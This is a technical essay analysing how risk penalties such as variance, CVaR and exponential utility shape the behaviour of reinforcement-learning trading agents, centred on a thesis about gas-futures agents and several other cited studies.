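Hanetho writes that above λ = 0.1 an agent becomes so risk-averse that it "hardly participates in the market". The only higher value tested was 0.2, and the results for it don't fit this description well. At λ = 0.2, the agents' standard deviation was about a third of buy-and-hold's, the same as if they had constantly held a position of one third. They earned 62% of the buy-and-hold return and lost an average of 39% from their highest point to their lowest.

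An agent could reach the same standard deviation by holding a full position about 11% of the time and nothing otherwise, which would fit the remark better. We would need the average position size to tell which description is right, but the results table doesn't include it. However, Hanetho observes that the cautious agents preferred smaller positions and missed much of the price rise from mid-2020 onwards, which is consistent with trading throughout on a smaller scale.

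The table suggests that raising λ above 0.1 has little further effect, rather than causing agents to stop trading. Anyone using λ as a risk setting may therefore be unable to reduce risk much below a level that many investors would still consider high.

### A small penalty with a large effect

The following points are inferences from the equations in the thesis, and the software that ran the experiment may differ in some details.

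The penalties are surprisingly small. If returns are independent over time, their average and variance both grow in proportion to time, so the trade-off can be worked out with annual figures. Buy-and-hold had an annual variance of 0.721², or 0.52, so at λ = 0.01 the penalty on a full position is 0.0052 a year, about half a percentage point of return. Halving this position would reduce the penalty by about 0.4 percentage points and the return by half, or about 13.5 percentage points for buy-and-hold. Yet the agents trained with λ = 0.01 had a standard deviation 35% lower than the unpenalised agents.

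Scoring all the agents by the same rule gives another check. With λ = 0.2, the score is the annual return minus 0.2 times the annual variance:

| Agents trained with | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.24 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.28 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.19 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.16 |

The agents trained with λ = 0.2 became more cautious than that value justifies. Their test results rank last when scored by the objective they were trained on, and an investor would need a λ of roughly 1.6 to prefer them to the results of the agents trained with λ = 0.01. This comparison is approximate because the test results are ordinary returns and the reward uses logarithmic returns, but 1.6 is far above 0.2.

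One possible explanation is a difference in units. If the software measured returns in percent rather than as fractions, for example, the variance would be 10,000 times larger and the average return 100 times larger, so a λ of 0.01 would have the effect of a λ of 1. Whatever the cause, changing λ did change the agents' risk, but we can't tell from λ alone the rate at which they traded profit against risk.

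The logarithm in the reward also affects the agents' attitude to risk. Hanetho describes an agent with λ = 0 as risk-neutral, which is true for logarithmic returns but not for money. Suppose the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%. A full position in either direction breaks even on average. But the logarithms of the two price ratios are 0.095 and −0.105, so the average reward is −0.005 for betting on a rise and +0.005 for betting on a fall. For comparison, the variance penalty at λ = 0.2 would be 0.002 for either position.

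This effect is about half the variance of the price moves, multiplied by the position. At the volatility of the test period, it subtracts about 0.26 a year from the reward of a full long position and adds the same amount to that of a full short position. The largest variance penalty in the experiment subtracts only 0.10. A rise in volatility therefore increases the reward for short positions relative to long ones, even if λ and the average price change in money terms are both zero.

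### One reward for sixty windows

Each new return enters the variance calculation for the next 60 rewards, but the training algorithms credit each action only with the reward immediately after it. When a position leads to an unusually large gain or loss, the algorithms therefore attribute to it only a small part of the penalty it causes.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and a new return lies 5 percentage points from the average of its window. Its squared distance from the average is 0.0025, and it contributes a sixtieth of that to the 60-step variance, so the immediate penalty is about 0.000008. The same return then lowers each of the next 59 rewards by a similar amount, for a total of about 0.0005, but the algorithms attribute those later penalties to later actions.

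The other 59 returns in the window are already fixed when the agent acts. In the actor-only algorithm they contribute zero on average, just as rewards earned before an action do in ordinary REINFORCE. For these agents the penalty acts as if λ were 60 times smaller, so the largest setting, 0.2, has an effective value of about 0.003. This makes the large effect of λ even harder to explain from the equations.

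The actor-critic agents may respond differently. The critic learns to predict rewards from examples, and an agent with a large position now has often held a large position for some time. High variance in the window will therefore tend to coincide with large current positions, and an imperfect critic may attribute all of that variance to the current position. The actor would then be trained on an overestimate of the current position's immediate effect on the penalty. Hanetho did not test this explanation, but it would fit the results, because the average standard deviation fell by 67% between λ = 0 and λ = 0.2 for the actor-critic agents, compared with 49% for the actor-only agents.

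The study that supplied the variance term doesn't have this problem, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance over a whole batch of returns and differentiated the complete expression. Their gradient therefore includes the full effect of each position on the variance. In their experiments, raising λ a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1, lowered the standard deviation by only 5% to 14%, depending on the data set. This modest effect is consistent with the size of the penalty, which at λ = 0.1 is only about 4% of the average logarithmic return on one data set.

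A developer could fix the credit problem in the gas experiment by giving each action the sum of the next 60 rewards, but this would make learning noisier. It would be simpler to penalise the squared distance of each return from a running average, as in the reward volatility objective of Bisi and colleagues. Each action's reward would then include the whole penalty for the return it produced.

### What the network can see of volatility

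Before prices reach the network, Hanetho converts them to logarithmic changes from the previous closing price, divides them by a measure of volatility over the last 60 observations, and clips the results to between −1 and 1. The method follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, in which Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2019) divide returns by their standard deviation. The formula in the thesis uses the variance instead. This is probably a notation error, because dividing by the variance would turn a typical price move in the test period into a value of about 7, and nearly all the network's inputs would be clipped to 1 or −1.

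Scaling the inputs makes learning easier, but it removes information about the level of volatility. If all price moves double and stay doubled, the inputs soon look the same as before, because both the moves and the volatility they are divided by have doubled. The network can detect a sudden change only until the 60-observation window fills with new data, which takes about two weeks. After that, it cannot distinguish a turbulent market from a calm one with the same pattern of ups and downs.

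A frozen network of this kind would tend to take the same positions in both markets, so its exposure would differ between them. A larger λ during training might produce a network that takes smaller positions in general, but the network would have no lasting signal to reduce them further when volatility rises.

Zhang, Zohren and Roberts solve this outside the network. They multiply each position by a target volatility and divide it by the market's recent volatility, so the agent takes smaller positions when prices swing more. Hanetho adopted their input scaling but not their position scaling. In the gas experiment, any lasting adjustment to a more volatile market therefore had to come from further training.

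### Learning during the energy crisis

The agents kept training during the test period. Hanetho reports that they "continuously refit themselves" and believes that adjusting quickly to new data helped the CNN agents. By the time gas prices surged in 2021, the agents had four more years of experience, and they still received rewards that included the variance penalty during the crisis.

The test therefore measured a system that was still learning with its risk term active. It did not show whether a frozen policy trained on calmer prices keeps its risk tolerance. It also could not show how much protection refitting gives when markets change, because it had no frozen agents for comparison.

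The amount of learning probably differed greatly between the two algorithms. According to the pseudocode, an actor-only agent updates its network once per 128 observations, or about 80 times in the six-year test, while an actor-critic agent updates after every observation, or about 10,000 times.

Hanetho set the randomness of the actor-only agents' positions to zero for the test, but their algorithm learns from the difference between the position the agent draws and the position the network outputs. Without randomness, this difference is always zero and the formula gives no usable update. Either some randomness remained, the agents learned in a way the formula does not describe, or they did not learn during the test at all. In the last case they were frozen, and their results would need a quite different interpretation.

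Hanetho warns that continued learning during a long fall in prices can teach an agent to bet permanently on falling prices, with disastrous results when the market turns. Recent data are the most relevant in a changing market, but a short stretch of noisy prices may not be enough to train a complex network.

Even with these uncertainties resolved, the published figures would not show whether λ kept the agents' risk stable, because the results table gives a single standard deviation for 2017 to 2022. A developer would need separate figures for the calm years and the crisis to see whether exposure stayed constant, rose with the market, or rose by less. The table does show that stricter settings mostly produced more cautious agents than looser ones over this one period, which is the weaker, rank-based kind of stability.

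### One contract in a market without friction

The experiment covers one contract in one market. Hanetho expects that the method would need only small changes to work for a portfolio, but did not test this. An agent trading a single contract can reduce risk only by taking smaller positions or timing its trades better, while an agent with several assets could also hold ones whose prices move in different directions.

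The simulated market is also easier to trade in than a real one. Every order goes through at the last quoted price, whatever its size, and the agent's trades never move that price. The agent can trade any fraction of a contract and bet on falling prices at no extra cost. Hanetho says these assumptions may inflate the results and advises reading them with great caution.

The comparison with buy-and-hold also has a weakness, which the thesis acknowledges. Futures expire, so an investor who wants to hold for six years has to keep replacing each contract with the next. The new contract usually has a different price, but the investor doesn't gain or lose money from this gap. Zhang, Zohren and Roberts used price series adjusted for such gaps. Hanetho describes no such adjustment, and without one, some of the measured returns and variance would come from the gaps.

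The most important simplification for risk tolerance is that the agent can always get out. It can cut its position from 1 to 0 immediately, at the quoted price, for a fee of 0.02%. In a real crisis, buyers may disappear just when many traders want to sell, and the price can jump before an order goes through. An agent trained in the simulated market has never had a loss it could not stop at the next step, so the variance in its reward does not reflect that danger. The position limits also protect the agent, because even with λ = 0 it cannot borrow to enlarge its bets. Outside markets, an agent may have no cap on its stakes and no easy way to undo an action.

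## Why the coefficient and the learned behaviour come apart

At λ = 0.01, the gas-trading agents became far more cautious than their reward formula would justify, possibly because of a difference in units. Such a difference is the simplest reason a coefficient can have an unexpected effect. Two other reasons are that algorithms estimate risk in different ways and that an agent can often avoid risk by doing nothing.

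### Dollars, cents and rescaled rewards

At λ = 0.004 per dollar, the agent in the earlier example is indifferent between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the developer records rewards in cents but leaves λ at 0.004, the gamble's average becomes 5,000 and its variance 25,000,000. The gamble then scores 5,000 − 100,000 = −95,000, compared with 4,000 for the sure amount. To make the agent indifferent again, the developer has to lower λ to 0.00004.

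In general, multiplying every reward by k multiplies the average by k but the variance by k²:

kJ − λk²V = k(J − λkV)

The agent behaves as if λ were k times larger, so the developer must divide λ by k to keep the same attitude to risk. This also applies to the coefficient a, but not to the tail fraction q.

Large returns can make training unstable, but Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *An Alternative to Variance* that shrinking the rewards to prevent this may change which policy is best. They propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between the returns of two independent runs. Two coin flips differ by $100 half the time, so the Gini deviation is 25 in dollars and 2,500 in cents. A coefficient of 0.4 makes the agent indifferent in both units.

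### What PPO and GRPO do to a risk term

Training software often rescales rewards automatically. Many implementations of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, divide rewards by σ, a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. If the software calculates the variance penalty after this step, the effective coefficient is λ/σ. With λ at 0.2, that is 0.004 per dollar when σ is $50 and 0.0004 per dollar when σ is $500. As the agent becomes more cautious during training, σ falls, which raises the effective coefficient and strengthens the penalty. Some implementations also cut off extreme rewards, so a disastrous loss may count no more than a fairly bad one.

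PPO learns from advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's average in that situation. Most implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation, s. If the penalty is already part of each reward, this division scales gain and penalty equally, so λ still sets the same trade-off between them.

The result is different if the algorithm adds the risk gradient separately, as the version of PPO in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does. Normalising the advantages would then divide the reward part of the update by s and leave the risk part unchanged, so λ would give risk s times as much weight relative to reward. PPO's limit on policy changes also covers only the reward part in this design, so the risk part can keep changing an action's probability after the limit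 has stopped the reward part from doing so.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a developer subtracts λ times the variance of the group's rewards from every reward. The mean falls by the same amount, so the penalty cancels out and λ has no effect at any value. The penalty must differ between answers to have an effect, for example by depending on each reward's squared distance from the group mean.

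If the developer instead applies exponential utility to the rewards before GRPO normalises them, the risk setting keeps part of its effect. In a group with rewards of 100, 40 and 0, the utility function moves the 40 closer to the top, and normalisation preserves this shift. If a group contains only two different rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every increasing utility function gives the same normalised scores, so the risk setting has no effect. Normalisation also removes the size of the stakes. A prompt whose answers differ by $1 changes the policy about as much as one whose answers differ by $1,000, although exponential utility treats these cases very differently.

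### Successes that CVaR training never uses

CVaR avoids the problem with units, but an algorithm that learns only from the worst runs can miss good behaviour it has already sampled. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze with a goal worth 16 points, where each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. In a fifth of runs, a guard on the short route deducts an average of 32 points. The long route has a lower average score than the short one but does better in the worst 5% of runs, which was the training objective.

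During training, the agent took the long route in up to half the runs in a batch. None of these runs was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm learned nothing from them. In most batches, the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the goal, and all had a return of −32. This equalled the threshold v, so the update was zero.

Escape requires a batch with unusually few of these stuck runs, and such batches become rarer as batch size grows. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of runs are stuck, q is 0.05 and each batch has 400 runs, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

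Their remedy starts training at q = 1 and lowers q gradually, while sampling dangerous conditions, such as expensive guards, more often. Both parts were necessary in the maze. When q was lowered gradually without the extra sampling, the agent learned the short route, and the extra sampling alone left it unable to learn from successful runs. In a driving game with q = 0.01, the combination reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of runs by 28%. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than an agent trained with no risk term. The remedy only works if the developer can control the training conditions, as in a simulator.

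Return capping and quantile gradients don't need this control because they learn from every run. Luo and Delage compared the two methods in a similar maze with q = 0.1, using ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training. They updated the policy after every 20 runs, so the standard method learned from only two runs per update and failed to reach a reasonable policy. Return capping achieved high returns but failed to find the safe route with some seeds, whereas quantile gradients quickly produced a stable, safe policy. Return capping also requires the best policy's threshold v, which was known in this maze but which developers will rarely know.

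In a moon-landing simulation, Luo and Delage added a random reward, averaging zero, for landing on the right. Only agents trained with quantile gradients landed on the left almost every time.

### Noisy and exploding gradients

The variance gradient contains squared returns, so a few large returns can dominate an update. Luo and colleagues (2023) raised the goal reward in a maze from 20 to 40. The safe route contains no randomness, so its return has zero variance at either reward, but all three methods that penalised the variance of the total return got worse at finding it. The squared returns grow with the goal reward, and their effects on the gradient cancel only on average. Early in training, the larger reward also increases the actual variance, because some runs reach the goal and others don't.

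Luo and colleagues (2025) compared nine measures of spread. In a maze, the variance and a version of it that counts only below-average returns had much noisier gradients than the other measures, and training with them was unstable. The other seven led to safe policies. But a measure can still fail even if it scales in proportion to rewards, as the standard deviation and the Gini deviation both do. In a moon-landing task, agents trained with the standard deviation landed on the safe side less than 60% of the time, compared with over 80% for the Gini deviation.

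Under exponential utility with a = 10, a run with a return of −20 has about 10⁸⁷ times the weight of a run with a return of zero. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks only go up to about 10³⁸. When Granados and Pacheco used a = 10 in a small grid world without their stabilising method, the estimated values exploded and the agent could not reach its goal.

Their stabilised method succeeded at every setting in the pole-balancing test described earlier, but that task is deterministic, so the best policy is the same at every setting. The result shows that training no longer breaks down, but not that the setting controls caution. Tests on three simulated robots are more informative, because the robots could avoid regions with random rewards. In these tests, the method learned to avoid risk and outperformed an earlier exponential method in every task. Granados and Pacheco still advise tuning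 the coefficient for each task.

### When doing nothing scores best

Xia, Shi and Lin (2023), in *Stock Trading Strategy Developing Based on Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents to trade 29 large US stocks. The reward was the daily change in the account's value. To make an agent risk-averse, they multiplied each daily loss by a fixed factor. When the factor was too large, the agent stopped trading to avoid losing money on the 0.1% trading fee. They settled on a factor of 1.05.

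The usable range can be narrow, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a portfolio gains 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1% and normally distributed returns. Its losses, averaged over all days, are about 0.37% a day. Multiplying losses by a factor of 1.05 adds a penalty of about 0.02%, which leaves a positive score. Above a factor of about 1.13, the penalty exceeds the average gain and holding cash scores higher. A smaller position doesn't help, because halving it halves both the gain and the penalty. As the factor rises, the best position therefore jumps from the largest allowed to none.

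CVaR has the same property. If yearly returns are normally distributed with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, their CVaR is positive only when the tail fraction q is above about 0.7. For smaller q, an agent that can hold cash scores best by never investing.

With a variance penalty, halving the position cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the best position shrinks gradually as λ rises. If the agent can choose any position size and the expected gain exceeds the costs, a small enough position always beats none. This is consistent with the gas-trading agents, which seem to have reduced their positions without leaving the market. When the choice is all or nothing, a variance penalty can also lead to inaction. The $100 coin flip, for example, scores below zero once λ exceeds 0.02 per dollar.

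An agent can also get stuck doing nothing when acting would score better. If it fails almost every time at the start of training, its returns vary little, and its first successes increase the variance. If success adds D points to the return, a variance penalty with coefficient λ initially pushes the agent away from success whenever λ is greater than 1/D. For a success worth 100 points, this happens above λ = 0.01, even though an agent that always succeeded would have no variance and would score 100 points more than one that always failed.

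Penalties on the variance of per-step rewards can have a similar effect. In a 2023 moon-landing test by Luo and colleagues, a safe landing earned 100 points, far more than any other step earned. One method's penalty turned this reward negative, and its agent did not learn to land.

### Measuring what a setting does

Even at a factor of 1.05, the stock-trading results are ambiguous. Over 16 months of testing, the risk-averse agent, which was trained with a penalty on losses, had a higher Sharpe ratio than the ordinary agent (2.28 compared with 2.01). But it was riskier when measured by its largest fall from a previous peak, which was about 9.5%, compared with about 8% for the ordinary agent.

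A developer can find out what a setting does by running a sweep, training agents at several settings, including zero, with several random seeds for each. The useful range is rarely known in advance, so the first values should differ by large factors, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The developer then measures each agent's risk in new runs and plots it against the setting. The plot should include the average return and how often or how heavily the agent acts, because an agent that has stopped acting can look like a cautious one.

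Luo and colleagues ran such a sweep in their 2025 maze, with ten seeds per setting. Some measures of spread produced safe behaviour over a wide range of λ, while the distance between a high and a low quantile did so only over a very narrow one. The maze offers essentially two routes, so this sweep shows the values of λ at which agents switch routes. Testing for gradual control requires a task in which the agent can adjust how much risk it takes by degrees, such as choosing the size of a trading position.

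The response should also be monotone, with each stricter setting leading to less risk. Checking this separately for each seed and each type of agent is best, because averages can hide reversals like the one in the gas experiment. If two neighbouring settings had the same effect, the stricter one would appear safer in all ten seeds in only about one in 1,000 sweeps.

Unit errors need a separate test, because a coefficient can produce a monotone response and still be wrong by a factor of 100. The developer can multiply all rewards by 100, divide λ by 100 and retrain, adjusting the learning rate if necessary. If the agents' behaviour changes by more than it varies between seeds, the software is probably rescaling something. Running the same training code on the coin flip with different sure amounts also helps. At λ = 0.004 per dollar, the agent should switch from the gamble to the sure amount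 once the sure amount reaches about $40.

With a reliable plot, the developer can choose a level of risk directly, for instance by finding the λ at which the standard deviation is 10% a year. That λ applies only to the reward scale, software and environment used in the sweep.

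## Trading agents when the market changes

To see what a risk setting can mean once conditions change, consider an agent that invests a share w of its capital and maximises the expected daily gain minus a variance penalty:

wμ − λw²σ²

Here μ is the asset's average daily return and σ is its standard deviation. The best position is w = μ/(2λσ²). With μ = 0.0002, σ = 0.01 and λ = 2, the agent invests half its capital, and its daily profit has a standard deviation of 0.5% of capital. If σ doubles to 0.02 and μ stays the same, each kind of stability requires a different position:

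| What stays the same | Position | Standard deviation of daily profit | λ that would justify the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Exposure | 0.25 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Preference | 0.125 | 0.25% | 2 |

A frozen policy that cannot detect volatility still holds a position of 0.5, which now carries twice the original risk. The policy acts as if its λ had fallen from 2 to 0.5, and its position is now worse than holding nothing under its original objective. An agent re-optimised with λ = 2 cuts its position to 0.125, which carries half the original risk. A position of 0.25 would keep risk constant.

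The position that keeps the preference stable also depends on the average return, μ. If μ doubled along with the volatility, the re-optimised agent would hold 0.25. If μ quadrupled while the volatility doubled, it would hold 0.5, the same as the frozen agent. Judging whether an agent kept its preference therefore requires knowing the expected gains as well as its positions and losses.

A good way to test a risk setting would be to train agents at several settings, freeze them, and run them in a market unlike the one they trained in. The Oslo gas experiment included a crisis, but its agents were designed to keep learning during it.

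### Several settings in a new market

Hêche and colleagues came close to running this test. They divided Dutch gas futures data from 2017 to 2022 into four pairs of training and test periods and trained new agents for each pair. Each test lasted 90 days, apparently without further learning, and the distribution of daily price changes differed markedly between test periods. The three algorithms, C51, QR-DQN and IQN, estimate the whole distribution of future reward for each possible trade rather than using policy gradients, and the agent makes the trade with the highest CVaR.

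The agents could hold up to ten contracts in either direction. The table shows how often they held at least seven on a volatile day, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A smaller tail fraction q should make an agent more cautious.

| q | C51, average | QR-DQN, average | IQN, average | IQN, test 1 | IQN, test 2 | IQN, test 3 | IQN, test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 43 | 50 | 61 | 57 | 53 | 78 | 55 |
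| 0.9 | 36 | 57 | 58 | 57 | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 67 | 45 | 61 | 67 | 10 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 67 | 32 | 61 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 60 | 13 | 46 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 64 | 21 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, IQN and C51 became more cautious as q fell, with one exception each. QR-DQN took more risk at every CVaR setting than it did without CVaR.

Within single test periods, even IQN did not respond reliably to changes in q. At q = 0.1, its profit was exactly zero in three of the four tests, so it presumably never traded. In the other test it took more risk than at any other setting, so the average of 21% is not representative of either outcome. CVaR can favour either the largest position or none, so such jumps are unsurprising. Chance may also play a part. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of days, which suggests that each figure comes from a single trained agent.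 These results do not support using q for fine adjustments.

The reward may have weakened the effect of q. It multiplies the position by the day's price change and divides by the standard deviation of the last ten changes, including the newest. A contract therefore adds about the same risk to the reward on volatile days as on calm ones, even though more money is at risk. After a quiet spell, a sudden price jump changes the reward by about three units per contract, however large the jump is, because it also raises the standard deviation. The reward therefore shrinks the extreme losses that CVaR is supposed to respond to.

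Jonnalagadda and colleagues tested exponential utility over a longer period. Their agents divided money among ten large US stocks and the rest of the market, with no limit on borrowing or on bets against a stock. The researchers trained the agents on data from 2013 to 2019, chose settings using 2020, and tested on 2021 to 2023, apparently with frozen policies. The test period included the long fall in share prices in 2022. In the table, positive values of the coefficient a mean caution and negative values mean boldness. Total positions include bets in both directions.

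| a | Total positions relative to capital | Return, 2021–2023 | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | +46% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | +24% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | +22% | 23% |
| 0 | 8.8 | −90% | 130% |
| −0.01 | 2.4 | −85% | 213% |
| −0.05 | 16 | −75% | 167% |
| −0.1 | 17 | −50% | 182% |

Drawdowns can exceed 100% here because the calculation adds up daily returns without compounding them.

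All three cautious agents made money, while the other four lost at least half their capital. But among the cautious agents, the one with the strictest setting had the largest drawdown. The agent with a = 0.05 had the smallest, partly because it bet against Apple and Microsoft, and growth stocks fell hardest in 2022. One three-year test cannot show whether that bet came from the risk setting or from luck.

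The risk term is also too small to explain the gap between a = 0 and a = 0.01. For an unleveraged portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1% and an average gain of 0.05%, the penalty at a = 0.01 is about one thousandth of the expected gain. The reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's growth, which already discourages volatility about 100 times as strongly as the penalty does. The neutral agent also learned from a different formula, because the algorithm adds a term for how predictable the next situation is at every setting except a = 0. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that this term biases the learned values, so some of the apparent effect of risk aversion may come from it.

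They selected a = 0.01 by its Sharpe ratio in 2020 and report that it also had the best ratio of the seven in the test. However, their Sharpe ratios conflict with their returns. The agent that gained 46% has a Sharpe ratio of −0.86 in the test, which is impossible if both figures come from the same run and the risk-free rate is zero. The returns and drawdowns are therefore a safer guide.

### What a tail objective protects against

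An agent trained on past disasters may learn to protect itself against those particular disasters. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained an agent to manage the risk of a dealer who trades options with clients. In the standard method, delta hedging, the dealer holds just enough of the underlying index to cancel the effect of small index moves on the options. The agent could hedge more or less. It trained on S&P 500 data from 1996 to 2017 to improve the worst 5% of outcomes. Its final policy then traded from 2018 to 2023.

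Over 40-day windows, the agent's average loss in the worst 5% of cases was 3.1% smaller than with delta hedging. This tail loss was 8.9% smaller in volatile falling markets but 7% to 10% larger in rising markets. The agent had learned to keep a position that gains when the index falls, especially after a fall had begun. That position protects the dealer in a crash but loses money when prices rise.

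The agent did not keep exposure stable. Its tail loss was 3.4 times as large in volatile falling markets as in calm rising ones, compared with 4.0 times for delta hedging. The agent observed only the index level and the options' sensitivity to it, so it had no direct measure of volatility.

Chen and colleagues also trained agents on two other targets, the loss exceeded in 5% of cases and the loss exceeded in 1%. The agent with the 1% target kept almost twice as large a bet on falling prices as the original agent, but this extra insurance did not reliably reduce the loss it was meant to limit. The agent reduced its target loss by only 0.4%, and in at least one training run it did worse than delta hedging.

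The evidence for the 3.1% improvement is also weak, because the test covers few separate crises. When Chen and colleagues resampled the history in blocks of about three months, the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

Agents trained with a tail objective can even have worse tail losses than agents trained without one. *FinRL-DeepSeek* (Benhenda, 2025) trained agents on US technology stocks from 2013 to 2018 and let them trade from 2019 to 2023, a period that included the pandemic crash and the 2022 decline. One version used PPO with a CVaR constraint. Another also used a language model to rate each stock's risk from news articles, and the rating raised or lowered the returns in the CVaR calculation by up to 10%.

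The constrained agent had larger tail losses than ordinary PPO, with a realised CVaR of −0.044 against −0.039. Strengthening the news signal did not steadily reduce tail risk either. CVaR was −0.044 with a signal strength of 0.1%, −0.037 with 1% and −0.044 with 10%. Benhenda varied only signal strength, not the tail fraction or the CVaR limit, so the experiment does not test a range of risk settings. Benhenda also observes that PPO seemed to do better in rising markets and the CVaR agent with news in falling ones, but this comes from a couple of training runs.

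An older approach is to train the agent under harsher conditions. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021) trained a risk-averse trader alongside an adversary that tried to reduce the trader's profit and make it more variable. They then tested the agents in a replay of real trading in a single stock, with disturbances added. Against the adversary, the agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for a risk-averse agent trained without one, but the first agent had already trained against that adversary. With randomly trading agents in the market instead, the gap was much smaller, at 1.07 compared with 0.95. Gao and colleagues did not compare different degrees of risk aversion, and their disturbances were artificial, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would perform in a real crisis.

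### Explicit rules for turbulent markets

A developer who knows that volatility matters can give the agent a measure of it and build in a response. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) combines PPO with a hand-written rule for investing in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agent's inputs include the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, and its training penalty for new losses grows with the VIX. The penalty coefficient is 0.05 at normal volatility and 0.1 when the VIX is two standard deviations above its past-year average.

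This design deliberately changes the agent's risk preference. In the opening example, doubling λ when volatility doubles would cut the position to 0.0625 and the risk to a quarter of its original level, whereas re-optimising with a constant λ would cut the risk only to half.

Duong and Huynh trained the agent on data from 2010 to 2017, chose the rule's weight using data from 2018 and 2019, and tested a frozen policy on data from 2020 to 2022. The policy invested an average of 88% of capital when the VIX was low and 43% when it was high. Its maximum drawdown was 18.5%, compared with 34.1% for buying and holding the fund, and it earned a higher return.

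The rule alone could account for this whole response. It sets a target from recent price trends and the VIX, such as 1 in a calm rising market, 0.5 in a stressed rising market and −0.8 in a crisis with falling prices. The final position is 60% of this target plus 40% of the network's choice. A network that always chose to invest everything would therefore hold positions of 1, 0.7 and −0.08 in these three cases. Ordinary PPO learned to stay fully invested in the same experiment.

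A fixed penalty coefficient did not reliably limit drawdown in the comparison agents. With a fixed drawdown penalty, the S&P 500 agent had a maximum drawdown of only 9.5% in the main run. Agents trained the same way on two other US stock funds bought and held, with drawdowns of 36% and 37%. In five repeated runs on the S&P 500 fund, the average drawdown was also about 36%. These runs are hard to reconcile with the main run, because they supposedly include the same random seed, but their reported spread is too small to include a drawdown of 9.5%.

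Duong and Huynh varied the weight of the rule only in the validation years, and they did not vary the penalty coefficient. As the weight rose from 30% to 70%, the maximum drawdown fell at every step, from 18.9% to 16.5%. A developer can calculate in advance how this weight will change the position for any given choice by the network, but cannot do the same for a training penalty.

Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026), in *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, check each portfolio before trading. They argue that a penalty can change an agent's average behaviour without preventing an unsafe portfolio on a particular day. Their system estimates each portfolio's worst-case loss from past errors and current news, and adjusts the portfolio if the estimate exceeds a limit. Without this check, PPO exceeded the limit on about 4% of test days. With it, PPO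 never did, but the annual return fell from 12.7% to 11.7%. The system prevents these breaches by design because they are defined by the same limit it enforces. Whether the limit contains actual losses in a new kind of crisis depends on how good the worst-case estimate is.

A language model's risk setting can be a written instruction. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave 14 models investor personas and put them through simulated crashes of three severities. Under stress, the models drifted from their mandates and sold in panic. This increased their losses, even though selling in a crash can look cautious. Restating the mandate through the agent's memory reduced panic selling and made maximum drawdowns 15% to 19% smaller at every severity. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), agents that received feedback about risk across 120 markets had drawdowns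 1.5 percentage points smaller than agents without it, but their returns were 4.5 points lower. The experiment did not vary the strength of the feedback.

### What refitting can repair

Refitting means retraining the policy on newer data with the same risk term. In the opening example, λ stays at 2, so retraining moves the policy toward the position of 0.125. A risk manager who wants constant exposure would still need a separate adjustment.

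An agent can relearn volatility much faster than the average return. If daily returns are independent and normally distributed, 60 days in the turbulent market give an estimate of σ with a standard error of about 9%. The standard error of the average return after 60 days is about 0.26% a day, 13 times the true average of 0.02%. It would take 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, for that error to fall to the size of the average itself. An agent that used both 60-day estimates would typically miss its best position by about 1.6 times its capital, while the frozen agent, which still holds 0.5, misses it by 0.375 times its capital.

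A longer history steadies the estimate of the average return but slows the response to the new volatility. Suppose the agent refits on 2,000 calm days and the latest 60 turbulent ones, weighting every day equally. Its estimate of σ rises only from 1% to 1.04%, so even if it knows the true average return, it cuts its position only from 0.5 to 0.46.

A developer can avoid part of this conflict by estimating volatility from recent data and expected gains from a longer history. One way is to scale positions by recent volatility outside the network, which directly targets stable exposure. This does not help much with rare losses, because at a tail fraction of 0.05, 60 days of data provide only three tail observations, which may not include a crash.

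Benhenda's agents did better with six years of training data than with three, although the trading periods also differed. Chen and colleagues tested more cleanly how much an updated volatility estimate helps. They trained one agent in a simulated market with volatility fixed at its 1996 to 2017 level, and its tail loss was 1.0% larger than that of delta hedging. They trained another with the actual volatility of the test period, which no trader could have known in advance, and it only matched delta hedging. Agents trained on real price histories and option quotes reduced the tail loss by 3.3% relative to delta hedging, even though their data ended in 2017. The older data contained crashes and changes in volatility that the simulator lacked, and these mattered more than having the right average volatility.

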